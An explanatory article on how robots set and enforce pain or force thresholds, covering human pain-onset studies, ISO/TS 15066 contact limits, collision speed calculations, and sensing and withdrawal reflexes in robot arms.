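# Fixed limits and learned sensitivity to harm in physical robots

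## What a pain threshold means in a robot

A pain threshold in a robot is a value of force, pressure or another measured quantity above which the control system treats a contact as harmful and makes the robot stop, pull back or press less. Engineers need such values because many useful jobs, such as fitting parts together, polishing surfaces and helping someone wash or dress, involve touching things or people. Some engineers write the value into the control software by hand. Others let the robot learn a sensitivity to harmful contact from data or trial and error, and some systems combine the two.

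A robot arm washing the forearm of a person lying in bed must press a wet cloth hard enough to clean the skin, but not so hard that it hurts someone who may be unable to pull away. In experiments reported in *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), a robot arm wiped blue powder off participants' limbs with a soft washcloth. The team raised the force threshold in the robot's control algorithm to 20 newtons (N), roughly the weight of two litres of water, because the large cloth spread the load. The average force stayed below 6 N.

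He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, set a different limit for a similar purpose. They simulated a person with soft tissue and movable joints, took 100 N from published measurements as the force at which pressure on the forearm muscle begins to hurt, and multiplied it by 0.35 for caution, which gave 35 N. They then compared several controllers for the robot arm. On the forearm tasks (touching, pushing and scrubbing), a controller in which a language model picks from scripted movements reached the forearm in 57 of 60 runs and finished the task in 54. VoxPoser, a planner that uses language and vision models to map out where the hand should go, also reached the forearm in 57 runs but finished the task in only 20, mostly because it pressed too weakly to push or scrub. Across all the body regions tested,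 the scripted controller exceeded the force limit in 36 of 140 runs. The simulated tissue was calibrated against a medical manikin, so the forces are realistic only to the extent that the manikin is.

Robots that bathe people are still some way from routine use in care. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026) judge that current systems lack the safety and reliability needed for complex, sustained contact with people.

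### Harm to the robot and harm to the person

A person's pain threshold, also called pain onset, is the lowest force or pressure at which they report that a contact begins to hurt. For a robot, the term usually means a load at which part of it is damaged or about to be.

Suppose the washing arm can push with 200 N all day without harming its joints, and the forearm underneath starts to hurt at 100 N. At 150 N the arm is comfortably within its own limit and well past the person's. Now put a delicate touch sensor on the end of the arm, one that breaks at 30 N. At 40 N the sensor is ruined and the person feels only a firm push. (The robot figures are invented, but nothing ties the two limits together in a real robot either.)

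Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) pointed out in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* that much research had gone into protecting people from robots and rather little into protecting robots from damage. Their controller, meant to protect the robot, sorts contacts into four classes. Under "no pain" the arm carries on and corrects for the disturbance. Under "light pain" it retracts smoothly, and under "moderate pain" it retracts quickly and further. Under "severe pain" it abandons the task and goes limp, with the motors only supporting the arm's own weight and damping its movement, until a human steps in.

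They tested this on a lightweight arm with a touch sensor at its tip. One person triggered every class, including severe pain, by pressing the sensor with a finger. The paper does not give the force that would have broken the arm. The boundaries between the classes are controller settings and do not indicate what the finger felt.

Kuehn and Haddadin suggest that better robot reflexes may also make collisions safer for people. That is plausible when pulling away from the load also reduces the force on the person. But if the far side of the washing arm bumps into a bed rail, a reflex that moves the arm away from the rail may push the cloth harder into the patient.

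Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered a robot arm with air-filled pads and made it withdraw when the pressure in a pad rose by more than 6 hectopascals. They chose that value in preliminary trials and warn that it is specific to their robot and skin. The units can mislead, because the value is a change in air pressure inside a pad and isn't directly comparable to a pain threshold measured on a human arm.

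### Nociception, pain and injury in people

A robot's pain threshold is hard to derive from human pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Specialised nerve cells called nociceptors respond to intense pressure, heat or chemicals and send signals to the spinal cord, which processes them and passes them to the brain. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles the experience that does. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes nociception as an input to the brain and pain as an output of it.

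Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Nociception can make a sleeping or sitting person shift position without any awareness of pain, while people with phantom limb pain feel pain in a limb they no longer have. Tissue damage is distinct from both. Some chronic conditions cause pain with no damage that a doctor can find, and pain can outlast the healing of an injury, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* sets out. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* deals with people who feel little or no pain. A robot washing such a person could not rely on complaints of pain to warn it of an injury.

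A person's pain threshold can also change. Inflammation or nerve injury can make a painful stimulus more painful (hyperalgesia) and can make an ordinary touch hurt (allodynia). After a fall, for example, even the stroke of a cloth may be unbearable.

Expectations also affect pain thresholds, and negative ones apparently have more effect than positive ones. In *No evidence that attentional bias towards pain-related words*, instructions that led participants to expect more pain changed both their pain threshold and their tolerance, compared with no treatment, while instructions to expect relief had no detectable effect. *Effects of Self-Efficacy and Outcome Expectations*, a trial with 15 people in each of five groups, similarly found that positive expectations did very little for pain thresholds and negative ones made pain perception worse. The pressure threshold also seemed easier to shift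 than the heat threshold, which is a problem for designers of robots that press on people. These were small experiments without robots, but a patient who had been told "this machine might hurt" would probably be affected too.

*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* reviews models in which the brain guesses at the state of the body. In these models, pain depends partly on what a person has learned to expect from past experience.

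According to *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (2024), existing electronic nociceptors could imitate several features of biological ones, but their response characteristics were fixed, whereas biological nociceptors adjust to conditions.

Robot engineers generally copy the protective function of pain without trying to reproduce the experience. Kuehn and Haddadin model only the nociceptive signals, despite their paper's title. Babayeva and colleagues prefer the term "artificial nociception" for the same reason. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* accepts that robots may never experience pain and argues that the mechanisms are still worth copying. A robot pain signal indicates that a contact is damaging the robot or is about to damage it. The term describes a function in a control system and does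 not imply that the robot feels anything.

### Force, pressure and stiffness

Force is how hard the robot pushes in total. Pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on. A push of 20 N through 100 square centimetres of washcloth gives a pressure of 2 kilopascals. If the cloth slips and the same push goes through one square centimetre of hard gripper, the pressure is 200 kilopascals. A robot that measures only force gets the same reading in both cases.

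Stiffness is how much force builds up for each unit of displacement. It matters because many robots work by position: the software commands a place for the hand to be, and the motors try to get it there. If that place happens to be slightly inside the patient's arm, the robot pushes. Impedance control makes the robot act like a spring and damper, so that the push grows in a predictable way:

$F = K(x_d - x) - Dv$

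Here $x_d$ is the commanded position, $x$ the actual position, $v$ the velocity, $K$ the stiffness and $D$ the damping. Kuehn and Haddadin used a stiffness of 5,000 N per metre in one simulation. At that stiffness, a hand held still 7 millimetres short of its commanded position pushes with 35 N, the most He and colleagues allow for a forearm. At a tenth of the stiffness, the same error produces 3.5 N. Lower stiffness therefore reduces the force caused by mistakes about where the arm is, but it may also leave the robot unable to scrub.

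### Contact-rich tasks

Washing is one of a group of jobs that always involve this trade-off. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call a task contact-rich when success requires dynamic and sustained physical contact with the environment, with motion and force tightly coupled. Their examples include inserting a peg in a hole, grinding a surface, cutting vegetables, pushing a box and massaging a person.

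The definition excludes many tasks that involve touching. It excludes obstacle avoidance because the robot can succeed without any contact, and simple pick-and-place because the contact stays the same once the gripper has closed. It also excludes throwing, hitting and catching because the contact lasts only a moment. It includes using a held tool on another object and turning an object between the fingers.

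The coupling makes these tasks harder to make safe. As Zhang and colleagues note, commanding a position into a stiff surface produces large forces, so nobody can judge whether a movement is safe from positions alone. "Avoid contact" also no longer works as a safety rule.

### Policies, penalties and constraints

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The washing arm's policy takes in camera images, joint angles and force readings and outputs the next small movement. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to maximize a numerical reward that the designers define.

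Designers can account for harm in training with either a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts from the reward. Suppose the robot arm earns one point for each percent of the forearm it cleans and loses 0.2 points for each newton above 35. Pressing at 40 N then loses one point. If the harder stroke cleans an extra three percent, the robot gains two points overall, so training will teach it to press at 40 N. Designers can increase the penalty, but enough extra cleaning can still outweigh it. With a constraint, the training procedure looks for the policy that cleans the most while keeping the force at or below 35 N. A policy that exceeds this limit doesn't count as a solution, however well it cleans.

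*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints in deep learning, concedes that a penalty is often the more natural choice for something that designers merely want to discourage. It objects to turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off for convenience. It also concedes that a policy which satisfies a constraint on its training data may break it on new cases, though penalties do no better there. A constraint used in training therefore does not physically prevent the finished robot from exceeding a limit.

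### Three questions and four designs

Asking whether a robot's sensitivity to harm is coded or learned combines three separate questions: where the pain threshold's value comes from, how the robot behaves below the threshold, and what enforces it.

A pain threshold can be well sourced even if the robot does nothing to enforce it, as with He and colleagues' 35 N limit. The number came from human pain data and a chosen safety factor. The robot followed either scripted movements or a planner's trajectories, and nothing enforced the limit while it moved. The researchers applied the limit afterwards, when they scored the runs.

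Four broad designs answer the questions differently.

| Design | Where the number comes from | Behaviour beneath it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop | Engineers set it | Usually programmed | A stop when the robot detects contact or excess force |
| Fixed limit with learned behaviour beneath it | Engineers set it | A learned policy | A separate layer that alters or blocks commands |
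| Limit tuned by trial | Tests or user feedback adjust it | Programmed or learned | A controller that reacts to the current value |
| Learned judgement of harm | No stated number | Learned | The learned model, through the reactions it triggers |

The simplest pain threshold is a fixed stop. Babayeva and colleagues say that in the standard industrial use of their robot skin, any detected collision stops the robot. That is sensible for an arm moving boxes past a worker, but a robot washing a person would stop at the first touch.

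A robot has more freedom when it learns how to behave within a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues describe safety filters that change a policy's commands only as much as needed to keep the contact force within bounds. Such a filter might limit the washing arm to 35 N while the policy determines how the arm follows the curve of the forearm. The policy can then change completely while the limit stays the same.

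Tuning by trial can mean setting a threshold before use or adjusting it during use. Babayeva and colleagues tuned their threshold of 6 hectopascals before the study and kept it fixed throughout. In *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the robot keeps a comfort threshold for each body part and adjusts it during use. If the user says "my stomach hurts a bit", the system treats this as a request for a small decrease on the abdomen, updates the threshold and retracts to a safe position. It then tests new priorities in a simulated copy of the scene before continuing.

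The robot may touch several body parts at once and cannot always satisfy every threshold, so its controller ranks the goals. It pursues each goal only with the freedom of movement left by those ranked above it, so the robot can exceed a comfort threshold near the bottom. Setting the threshold for the individual person is an advantage, but the threshold is a less strict limit than a hard stop.

The system in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* goes furthest in learning to judge harm. It learned to associate touch with harmful pressure and heat, using warnings from artificial nociceptors as punishment signals, and then made a robot arm pull away. After training, it could recognise a harmful stimulus even when a nociceptor was damaged. *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* models brain regions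 involved in pain with a network whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* relies on detecting unusual patterns in the skin's signals over space and time.

All three are about damage to the robot or its skin. None was built to judge what hurts the person under the cloth. An inspector who wanted to know whether such a robot would stay below 35 N on a forearm would find no setting to check and would have to measure the force it actually applies.

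## Deriving a limit from measurements of human pain

The washing arm's 35 N limit comes from a published value for the force at which pressure on the forearm starts to hurt. Researchers measure such forces by pressing on or striking volunteers until they report pain. Engineers then pick one value from the range of results and use a simple collision model to calculate how fast a robot can move without exceeding it.

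For industrial robots, the main reference is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It includes a mode called power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch people as long as the contact stays below set limits. Each part of the body has a limit for force and another for pressure, and both depend on whether the contact is quasi-static or transient. Quasi-static contact is clamping or slow pressing, as when a gripper traps a hand against a table. Transient contact is a brief impact after which the body part can recoil.

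### Pressing and striking volunteers

The specification's pressure limits for clamping come from the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). They used an algometer, which presses a rod against the body and records the force. An operator turned a hand crank to push an aluminium plunger, 14 mm square, against the skin, and the subject signalled when the pressure became slightly painful. The limits range from 110 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) at the temple and the jaw muscle to 300 N/cm² at the tip of the dominant index finger. One N/cm² is 10 kilopascals.

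*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports three later studies at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. Between 2015 and 2019, the team tested 112 volunteers of working age, after doctors had screened out anyone with a condition that might put them at risk or distort the results. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles just before the load was applied. The tests covered 28 of the 29 body points. The doctors ruled out the neck muscle because pressing on the nerves there could make someone lose consciousness and fall.

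For clamping, the team used the same type of algometer as Mainz. For impacts, they built a pendulum that struck a strapped-in body part slightly faster each time, up to 1.25 metres per second (m/s), until the subject said "stop". They estimated the pain threshold as the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one. They repeated the tests with two contact shapes, the hard plunger and a 30 mm wide disc of soft foam that spread the load.

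When the foam disc pressed on the forearm muscle, volunteers signalled pain at forces from 20 N to 325 N, with a median of 76 N. At the jaw muscle, the range was 4 N to 86 N. Some of this variation is within individuals, because each volunteer gave several readings. Pain thresholds were significantly higher in the dominant hand than in the other hand, and they differed between men and women in some body regions. Industrial workers did not differ significantly from everyone else.

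In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues in South Korea clamped 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29 at all 29 points. They kept increasing the load after the pain began, until each man could bear no more. Average pain onset ranged from 24 N at the most sensitive point to 107 N at the least sensitive, with a standard deviation at both points of more than 60 percent of the average. The average maximum the men could bear ranged from 90 N to 430 N.

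*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) describes an impact trial with 37 men aged 19 to 32. A pendulum of about 13 kg struck each man's shoulder muscle and thigh, and this time the researchers did not strap the body part down. A narrow-edged wedge caused pain at lower forces than a broad cylinder. The shoulder withstood more force than the thigh before it hurt, whereas the Fraunhofer team's impact tests gave the opposite order, with limits of 130 N for the shoulder muscle and 220 N for the thigh. The two trials differed in restraint, contact surfaces and subjects, so it is hard to tell whether the people or the apparatus caused the disagreement.

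### From a spread of answers to one number

A pain threshold can be 20 N for one person and 325 N for another, so setting a single limit requires choosing among the measured values. ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile, the value that only a quarter of the measured pain thresholds exceed. A robot that presses exactly at this limit would therefore cause at least slight pain in about three out of four volunteers.

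For the forearm muscle, the third quartile in the Fraunhofer clamping tests was 104 N, close to the 100 N from which He and colleagues started. Reducing that force by their safety factor of 0.35 therefore seems less excessive, and even the resulting 35 N is above the lowest reading of 20 N.

Only part of the specification comes directly from measurements made for the purpose. The clamping pressure limits are the Mainz values. The force limits are estimates from older literature, and ISO marked them as preliminary. Some of that literature dealt with forces that carry a low risk of minor injury, a looser criterion than the start of pain. Most of the impact limits are multiples of the clamping limits.

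The table compares some of the specification's clamping limits with the third quartiles for pain onset in the two later sets of clamping tests, as a check on those limits. Forces are in N and pressures in N/cm².

| Body point | Force: ISO/TS 15066 | Force: Behrens and Pliske | Force: Han and colleagues | Pressure: ISO/TS 15066 | Pressure: Behrens and Pliske | Pressure: Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
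| Jaw muscle | 65 | 50 | 36 | 110 | 30 | 23 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 50 | 120 | 70 | 39 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 37 | 140 | 40 | 39 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 45 | 180 | 60 | 70 |
| Tip of dominant index finger | 140 | 170 | 139 | 300 | 100 | 107 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 220 | 210 | 87 |

Most of the specification's limits are higher than the later measurements. At the breastbone, for instance, the specification allows a clamping force of 140 N. The highest of the 200 Fraunhofer readings there was 158 N, and nearly everyone would have been in pain before the robot reached the limit. The hand is an exception, since the Fraunhofer subjects tolerated more force there than the specification allows.

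The gap is widest for pressure, even though the Mainz study is the only part of the specification that measured pain directly. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test on a control group of 11 people. Pain began at similar forces to those from Mainz, but most of the pressures were far lower. Behrens and Pliske suggest that the Mainz team may have analysed its pressure data differently, because a difference in how the two teams ran the test should have shifted both force and pressure. They recommend replacing the Mainz limits in future standards.

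The study of eleven people would, on its own, be weak evidence against the Mainz limits, which were based on a hundred people. Han and colleagues also measured pressures far below those limits in 40 men, which makes the case against the limits a good deal stronger. However, both later teams used pressure-sensing film from the same manufacturer, so they could share a measurement error.

### From technical specification to standard

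In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218-2, the part of its industrial robot safety standard that covers complete installations. According to Zanella and colleagues, the revision carried over the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged into Annex M. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision as a "normative integration" of ISO/TS 15066. That is true of the method, which is now among the standard's requirements, but Annex M is informative, so its values are guidance on how to meet those requirements.

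So an engineer who has good evidence for a lower limit at the breastbone, for example, can use it without contradicting the standard. But the printed table will probably remain the default, because engineers have to justify departing from it.

The revision also stopped calling robots themselves "collaborative". The term now applies only to applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the layout of the workspace. This makes sense because the same arm can be allowed very different speeds depending on what it carries and what it might hit, as the calculation below shows.

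### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer has to convert a force limit into a limit on the arm's speed. The conversion uses a model of a collision with two masses and a spring, which Zanella and colleagues work through step by step.

In the model, the robot is a single mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that resists acceleration at the point of contact and in the direction of contact. A heavy robot can have a small effective mass if only its light wrist moves in that direction.

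After first contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. At some instant both move at the same speed $v_*$. The spring is then at its shortest, and the force on the tissue is at its peak. Because momentum is conserved,

$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is

$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \quad \mu = \dfrac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$

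The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass and is always smaller than either of the two masses. The model assumes that all the missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring pressing with force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

$v = \dfrac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$

When $F$ is set to the force limit, this is the highest speed at which the robot may make contact. Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed, and quadrupling the stiffness of the tissue halves it.

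ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. Critics have objected that real impacts involve some rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the spring is shortest and any rebound happens after that.

### Why impacts get twice the limit

People tolerate more force in a brief impact than in sustained clamping. The specification treats contacts shorter than half a second as transient and sets their limits at twice the clamping values, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the limits stay the same.

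The Fraunhofer measurements support setting a higher force limit for impact than for clamping, as this rule does, but not using the same factor for every part of the body. The ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant index finger. It was below two at 14 of the 25 tested points outside the head. At the breastbone it was 1.2, so doubling the clamping limit there would allow far too much force. On the palm, doubling would be somewhat cautious.

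### A worked example

Suppose an industrial arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg load. ISO/TS 15066 offers a rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 12 kg. The arm might strike a worker's chest, for which the calculation assumes an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, or 25,000 N per metre. The reduced mass is then

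$\mu = \dfrac{12 \times 40}{12 + 40} \approx 9.23\ \text{kg}$

The clamping force limit for the chest is 140 N, so the transient limit is 280 N, and the permitted speed is

$v = \dfrac{280}{\sqrt{9.23 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.58\ \text{m/s}$

That speed is less than half of walking pace. In this model, the force peaks about 30 milliseconds after first contact. The Korean impact trial measured average times of 28.5 to 40.6 milliseconds on the shoulder and thigh, so the model's timing is at least roughly consistent with measurements.

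The pressure limit needs a separate calculation. The clamping limit at the breastbone is 120 N/cm² and doubles to 240 N/cm² for an impact. If the robot touches the chest over an area of 1 cm², it reaches that pressure at 240 N, and the permitted speed falls to 0.50 m/s. If the corner of a gripper touches only 0.2 cm², the robot reaches the limit at 48 N and may move at just 0.10 m/s. The arm has to stay within both the force and pressure limits, so the lower of the two speeds applies.

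Replacing the specification's limits with the Fraunhofer impact results for the breastbone lowers the force limit from 280 N to 110 N. With the same robot and formula, the permitted speed drops from 0.58 m/s to 0.23 m/s, a factor of two and a half. Using the Fraunhofer pressure limit of 90 N/cm² over 1 cm² lowers it to 0.19 m/s.

### How well the assumptions hold

Unlike a linear spring, human tissue stiffens as it compresses, and it resists more when compressed quickly. Its apparent stiffness also depends on the object pressing on it. At the breastbone's pain threshold, the small plunger in the Fraunhofer clamping tests pressed with an average force of 41 N and had sunk in by an average of 9.2 mm. That is roughly 4.4 N per millimetre, about a sixth of the value in the worked example. A small hard object sinks into the skin more easily than a broad one, so the two values needn't agree. But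 if the lower one were right for the gripper corner, the permitted speed would be about 0.24 m/s instead of 0.10 m/s, so the linear-spring simplification errs on the side of caution here.

Contact area has a large effect on the permitted speed and is difficult to know in advance. Zanella and colleagues state that the permitted speed grows in proportion to the contact area, so that going from 1 cm² to 2 cm² doubles it. This holds only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. Behrens and Pliske describe a permitted force that rises with the contact area until it reaches the force limit and then stays constant. For the chest in the worked example, it reaches that limit at about 1.2 cm². Doubling the area from 1 cm² therefore raises the permitted speed only from 0.50 m/s to 0.58 m/s.

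One physiological reason for having both limits is that pain signals from neighbouring nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on once their sum reaches a threshold. Either a few strong signals from a small, hard contact or many weak signals from a broad one can reach that threshold.

Pressure is hard to measure during an impact. Researchers in the 2024 impact trial attached a pressure-sensing film to their pendulum but discarded its data because the film did not cover the contact surface evenly and was probably too slow to record the pressure peaks.

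Another error comes from the rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass, which gives one fixed value although the real effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues compared the fixed and posture-dependent values for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The rule of thumb gave 5.5 kg, which cut the permitted speed at the chest to 57 percent of the average they obtained from the posture-dependent mass. The rule is therefore cautious on average, but it can let the arm move too fast in postures where the effective mass is larger than the fixed value.

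The body's effective mass depends on whether the person can move away. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. It uses 75 kg for the thigh, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg back.

The 2 kg value is wrong if the forearm is lying on something solid, because a body part that cannot recoil behaves like an infinitely large mass, and $\mu$ becomes equal to $m_R$. For a 12 kg robot and a 2 kg forearm, $\mu$ rises from 1.7 kg to 12 kg, and the permitted speed falls by a factor of about 2.6. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but does not change the masses in the formula. They conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk, most of all for the neck, arms and hands. The washing arm's patient, whose forearm rests on a bed,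 is somewhere between the two cases, depending on how far the mattress gives.

The volunteers are also a poor match for such a patient. The Fraunhofer team excluded everyone above working age. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease or disorders of the nerves, muscles and joints, and tested subjects only when they were well rested and fed. These rules are sensible for an experiment, and factory workers may not differ much from the subjects, but people who need help with washing often do. As Hartmann and colleagues note, the first part of ISO 10218, which addresses robot manufacturers, explicitly excludes medical and healthcare robots, so anyone who applies its limits to a care robot is using them outside their intended field.

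### Whether the limits are too cautious

Some researchers complain instead that the limits make robots too slow to be worth using. Han and colleagues propose basing limits on the maximum bearable pain rather than pain onset. At the breastbone, this would raise the clamping force limit from 50 N to 246 N, based on the third quartiles in their data. They found redness or minor bruising in only a few subjects, and the specialist who examined the men judged that none needed hospital treatment. A day or two later, the tested spots hurt only when pressed.

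The results suggest a wide margin between the first pain and an injury, at least for slow clamping of healthy young men. They don't show that workers should have to accept strong pain whenever a robot makes a mistake. The volunteers had agreed to the load, knew it was coming and could stop it. Two of the authors worked for the company Safetics, as did two authors of the 2024 impact trial, which raises the same concern about slow robots.

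Zanella and colleagues attribute most of the lost speed to the robot's lack of information about possible collisions. If an arm cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, its programmer has to assume the face. With the rule-of-thumb mass, this limits the Panda arm to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person might also be trapped. If the arm could reliably detect that only the chest was within reach and that the person had room to recoil, its average permitted speed would be about 1.5 m/s, using the posture-dependent mass.

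The limits can be too high and the robots still too slow because the specification's force limits mostly exceed the forces at which the later volunteers began to feel pain, while worst-case assumptions about the body part, the robot's mass and clamping reduce the permitted speed. If robots could perceive the situation better, they would regain much of that speed without causing more pain. Zanella and colleagues write that most industrial installations lack such perception, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer simpler, cheaper systems.

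## Enforcing the limit in software and in the robot's skin

A force limit protects someone only if the robot reacts before the force goes far past it. The control system has to sense or estimate the force, compare it with the limit, and make the arm stop, pull back or give way. Each step adds some error or delay, and in a hard contact a delay of a few milliseconds is enough to do harm.

### Sensing the force

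A force sensor at the wrist measures the load on the tool directly, but it doesn't detect contact on the arm between the wrist and the base. If the washing arm's elbow leans on the patient's hip, the sensor still measures only the force on the cloth. Torque sensors in the joints respond to contact anywhere along the arm, although a push close to the base has little leverage and barely shows up.

Robots without such sensors can estimate contact forces from the current in their motors. The software calculates how much torque the movement should need, compares that with the torque indicated by the current, and attributes the difference to contact. Friction in the gears and errors in the assumed masses also produce a difference, so the estimate always contains some error.

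*Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) gives an idea of how large the error can be in a parallel robot, which moves a single platform with several legs at once. Estimated and measured forces differed enough that the researchers had to set the detection threshold by trial, at 12 N in each direction, so the robot did not detect gentler contacts. Twelve newtons would hurt hardly anyone on the forearm, but some Fraunhofer volunteers reported pain at the jaw from as little as 4 N. The robot took between 9 and 58 milliseconds to detect a contact.

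In the 72 experiments reported in *SafePR* (2025), a parallel robot detected contacts using only joint angles and motor currents. It detected contacts sooner when their peak force was higher, so such a system is slowest to detect a gentle squeeze.

A sensitive skin also shows where contact occurs. The arm that Babayeva and colleagues used has ten air-filled pads, each with one pressure sensor, so the software can tell which pad someone touched but not where on the pad. Readings arrived about 25 times a second, so a touch could take up to 40 milliseconds to appear in the data. The pressure also depended on the contact area, the robot's speed and the place touched, so the same force could give different readings. The skin's readings in hectopascals therefore could not be reliably converted into newtons to enforce a limit of 35 N.

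### Comparing it with the limit

The value that triggers a reaction has to be lower than the limit, because the force keeps rising while the robot reacts. It also has to be higher than the sensor's noise, or the robot will stop for no reason. If the sensor is noisy and the robot reacts slowly, there may be no value that meets both conditions.

Comparing a reading with a limit can produce a graded reaction instead of a simple yes or no. In the model of Babayeva and colleagues, the strength of the reaction grows from zero at their threshold of 6 hectopascals to 35 percent at 12 and 100 percent at 20. The 35 percent comes from an experiment on human reflexes, in which moderately painful stimuli moved people's joints about a third as far as strong ones.

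In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) used the same type of skin to detect and locate collisions. Their software calculated the arm's effective mass as it moved, used this to estimate the impact force, and chose a reaction to match. This avoids needless stops when a light part of the arm brushes against someone, but the decision then depends on one more estimate.

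### Stopping, retracting or yielding

Stopping is the simplest reaction and works well when the person can step away. But if the arm has trapped a hand against a table and stops and holds its position, it keeps squeezing the hand. Retracting the arm relieves the pressure if it moves in the right direction. The arm can also yield, with its motors supporting only its own weight, so the person can push it aside.

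*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports how quickly such reactions take effect. At a platform speed of about 0.4 m/s, the robot began to retract after 15 to 18 milliseconds, and the force peaked at 70 N. The force fell faster when the controller made the robot softer. Contact ended within 130 milliseconds in every test. But in some collisions and in the clamping tests, the reaction itself caused the peak force, which reached 60 N in those tests. *SafePR* reports that harder clamping took longer to release.

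The right direction for the robot to withdraw is not always obvious to the person being touched, either. Babayeva and colleagues compared three withdrawal movements. The first, a uniform reflex, always folded the arm towards its base by the same amount, wherever someone touched it. The second imitated the human arm and moved different joints depending on the place and strength of the touch. The third moved the touched pad straight away from the contact. In some postures, the first two could push the touched pad towards the person.

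Fifteen people tried all three by pressing the pads with one finger. When asked which felt safest, they gave the uniform reflex seven more votes than the next most popular, apparently because they could predict it. Their ratings of the three on a standard questionnaire of perceived safety hardly differed. The group was small and had a favourable attitude to robots, so other people may not share the preference. Still, people can evidently feel safest with a movement that sometimes goes the wrong way, so a designer can't rely on users' impressions to choose a reflex.

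### Ten milliseconds against a table

Suppose a robot moving at 0.25 m/s presses a hand against a table. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, three times the value used for the chest in the earlier calculation, and the robot takes 10 milliseconds to react. In that time it travels

$0.25\ \text{m/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s} = 2.5\ \text{mm}$

and the force grows by

$75\ \text{N/mm} \times 2.5\ \text{mm} \approx 188\ \text{N}$

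ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N for clamping a fingertip. The robot exceeds that force after 7.5 milliseconds, before the fastest detection in the 2023 tests of parallel robots. The later Fraunhofer measurements would raise the limit to 170 N, but at this speed the force rises by the extra 30 N in less than two milliseconds.

| Speed at contact | Force added in 10 ms | Time to reach 140 N |
|---|---|---|
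| 0.25 m/s | 188 N | 7.5 ms |
| 0.10 m/s | 75 N | 19 ms |
| 0.05 m/s | 38 N | 37 ms |

These figures assume that the robot keeps a constant speed while it presses and that the hand is equally stiff throughout. A real arm slows down as the force builds up, and a real hand is softer at first than after a millimetre or two of compression. If the motors stop driving at the instant of contact and an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg coasts into the hand, the force after 10 milliseconds is 169 N instead of 188 N. It peaks at 237 N about 20 milliseconds after contact.

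The arm reaches the hand with 0.375 joules of energy, but the hand can absorb only about 0.13 joules before the force reaches 140 N. Even a sensor with no delay would not keep the force below 140 N if it only cut the drive, so engineers have to limit the arm's speed or energy before contact. The speed formula from the previous section gives a limit of just under 0.15 m/s for this arm and a hand that cannot recoil. The robot must still detect the contact and stop pushing, because the formula covers only the arm's momentum.

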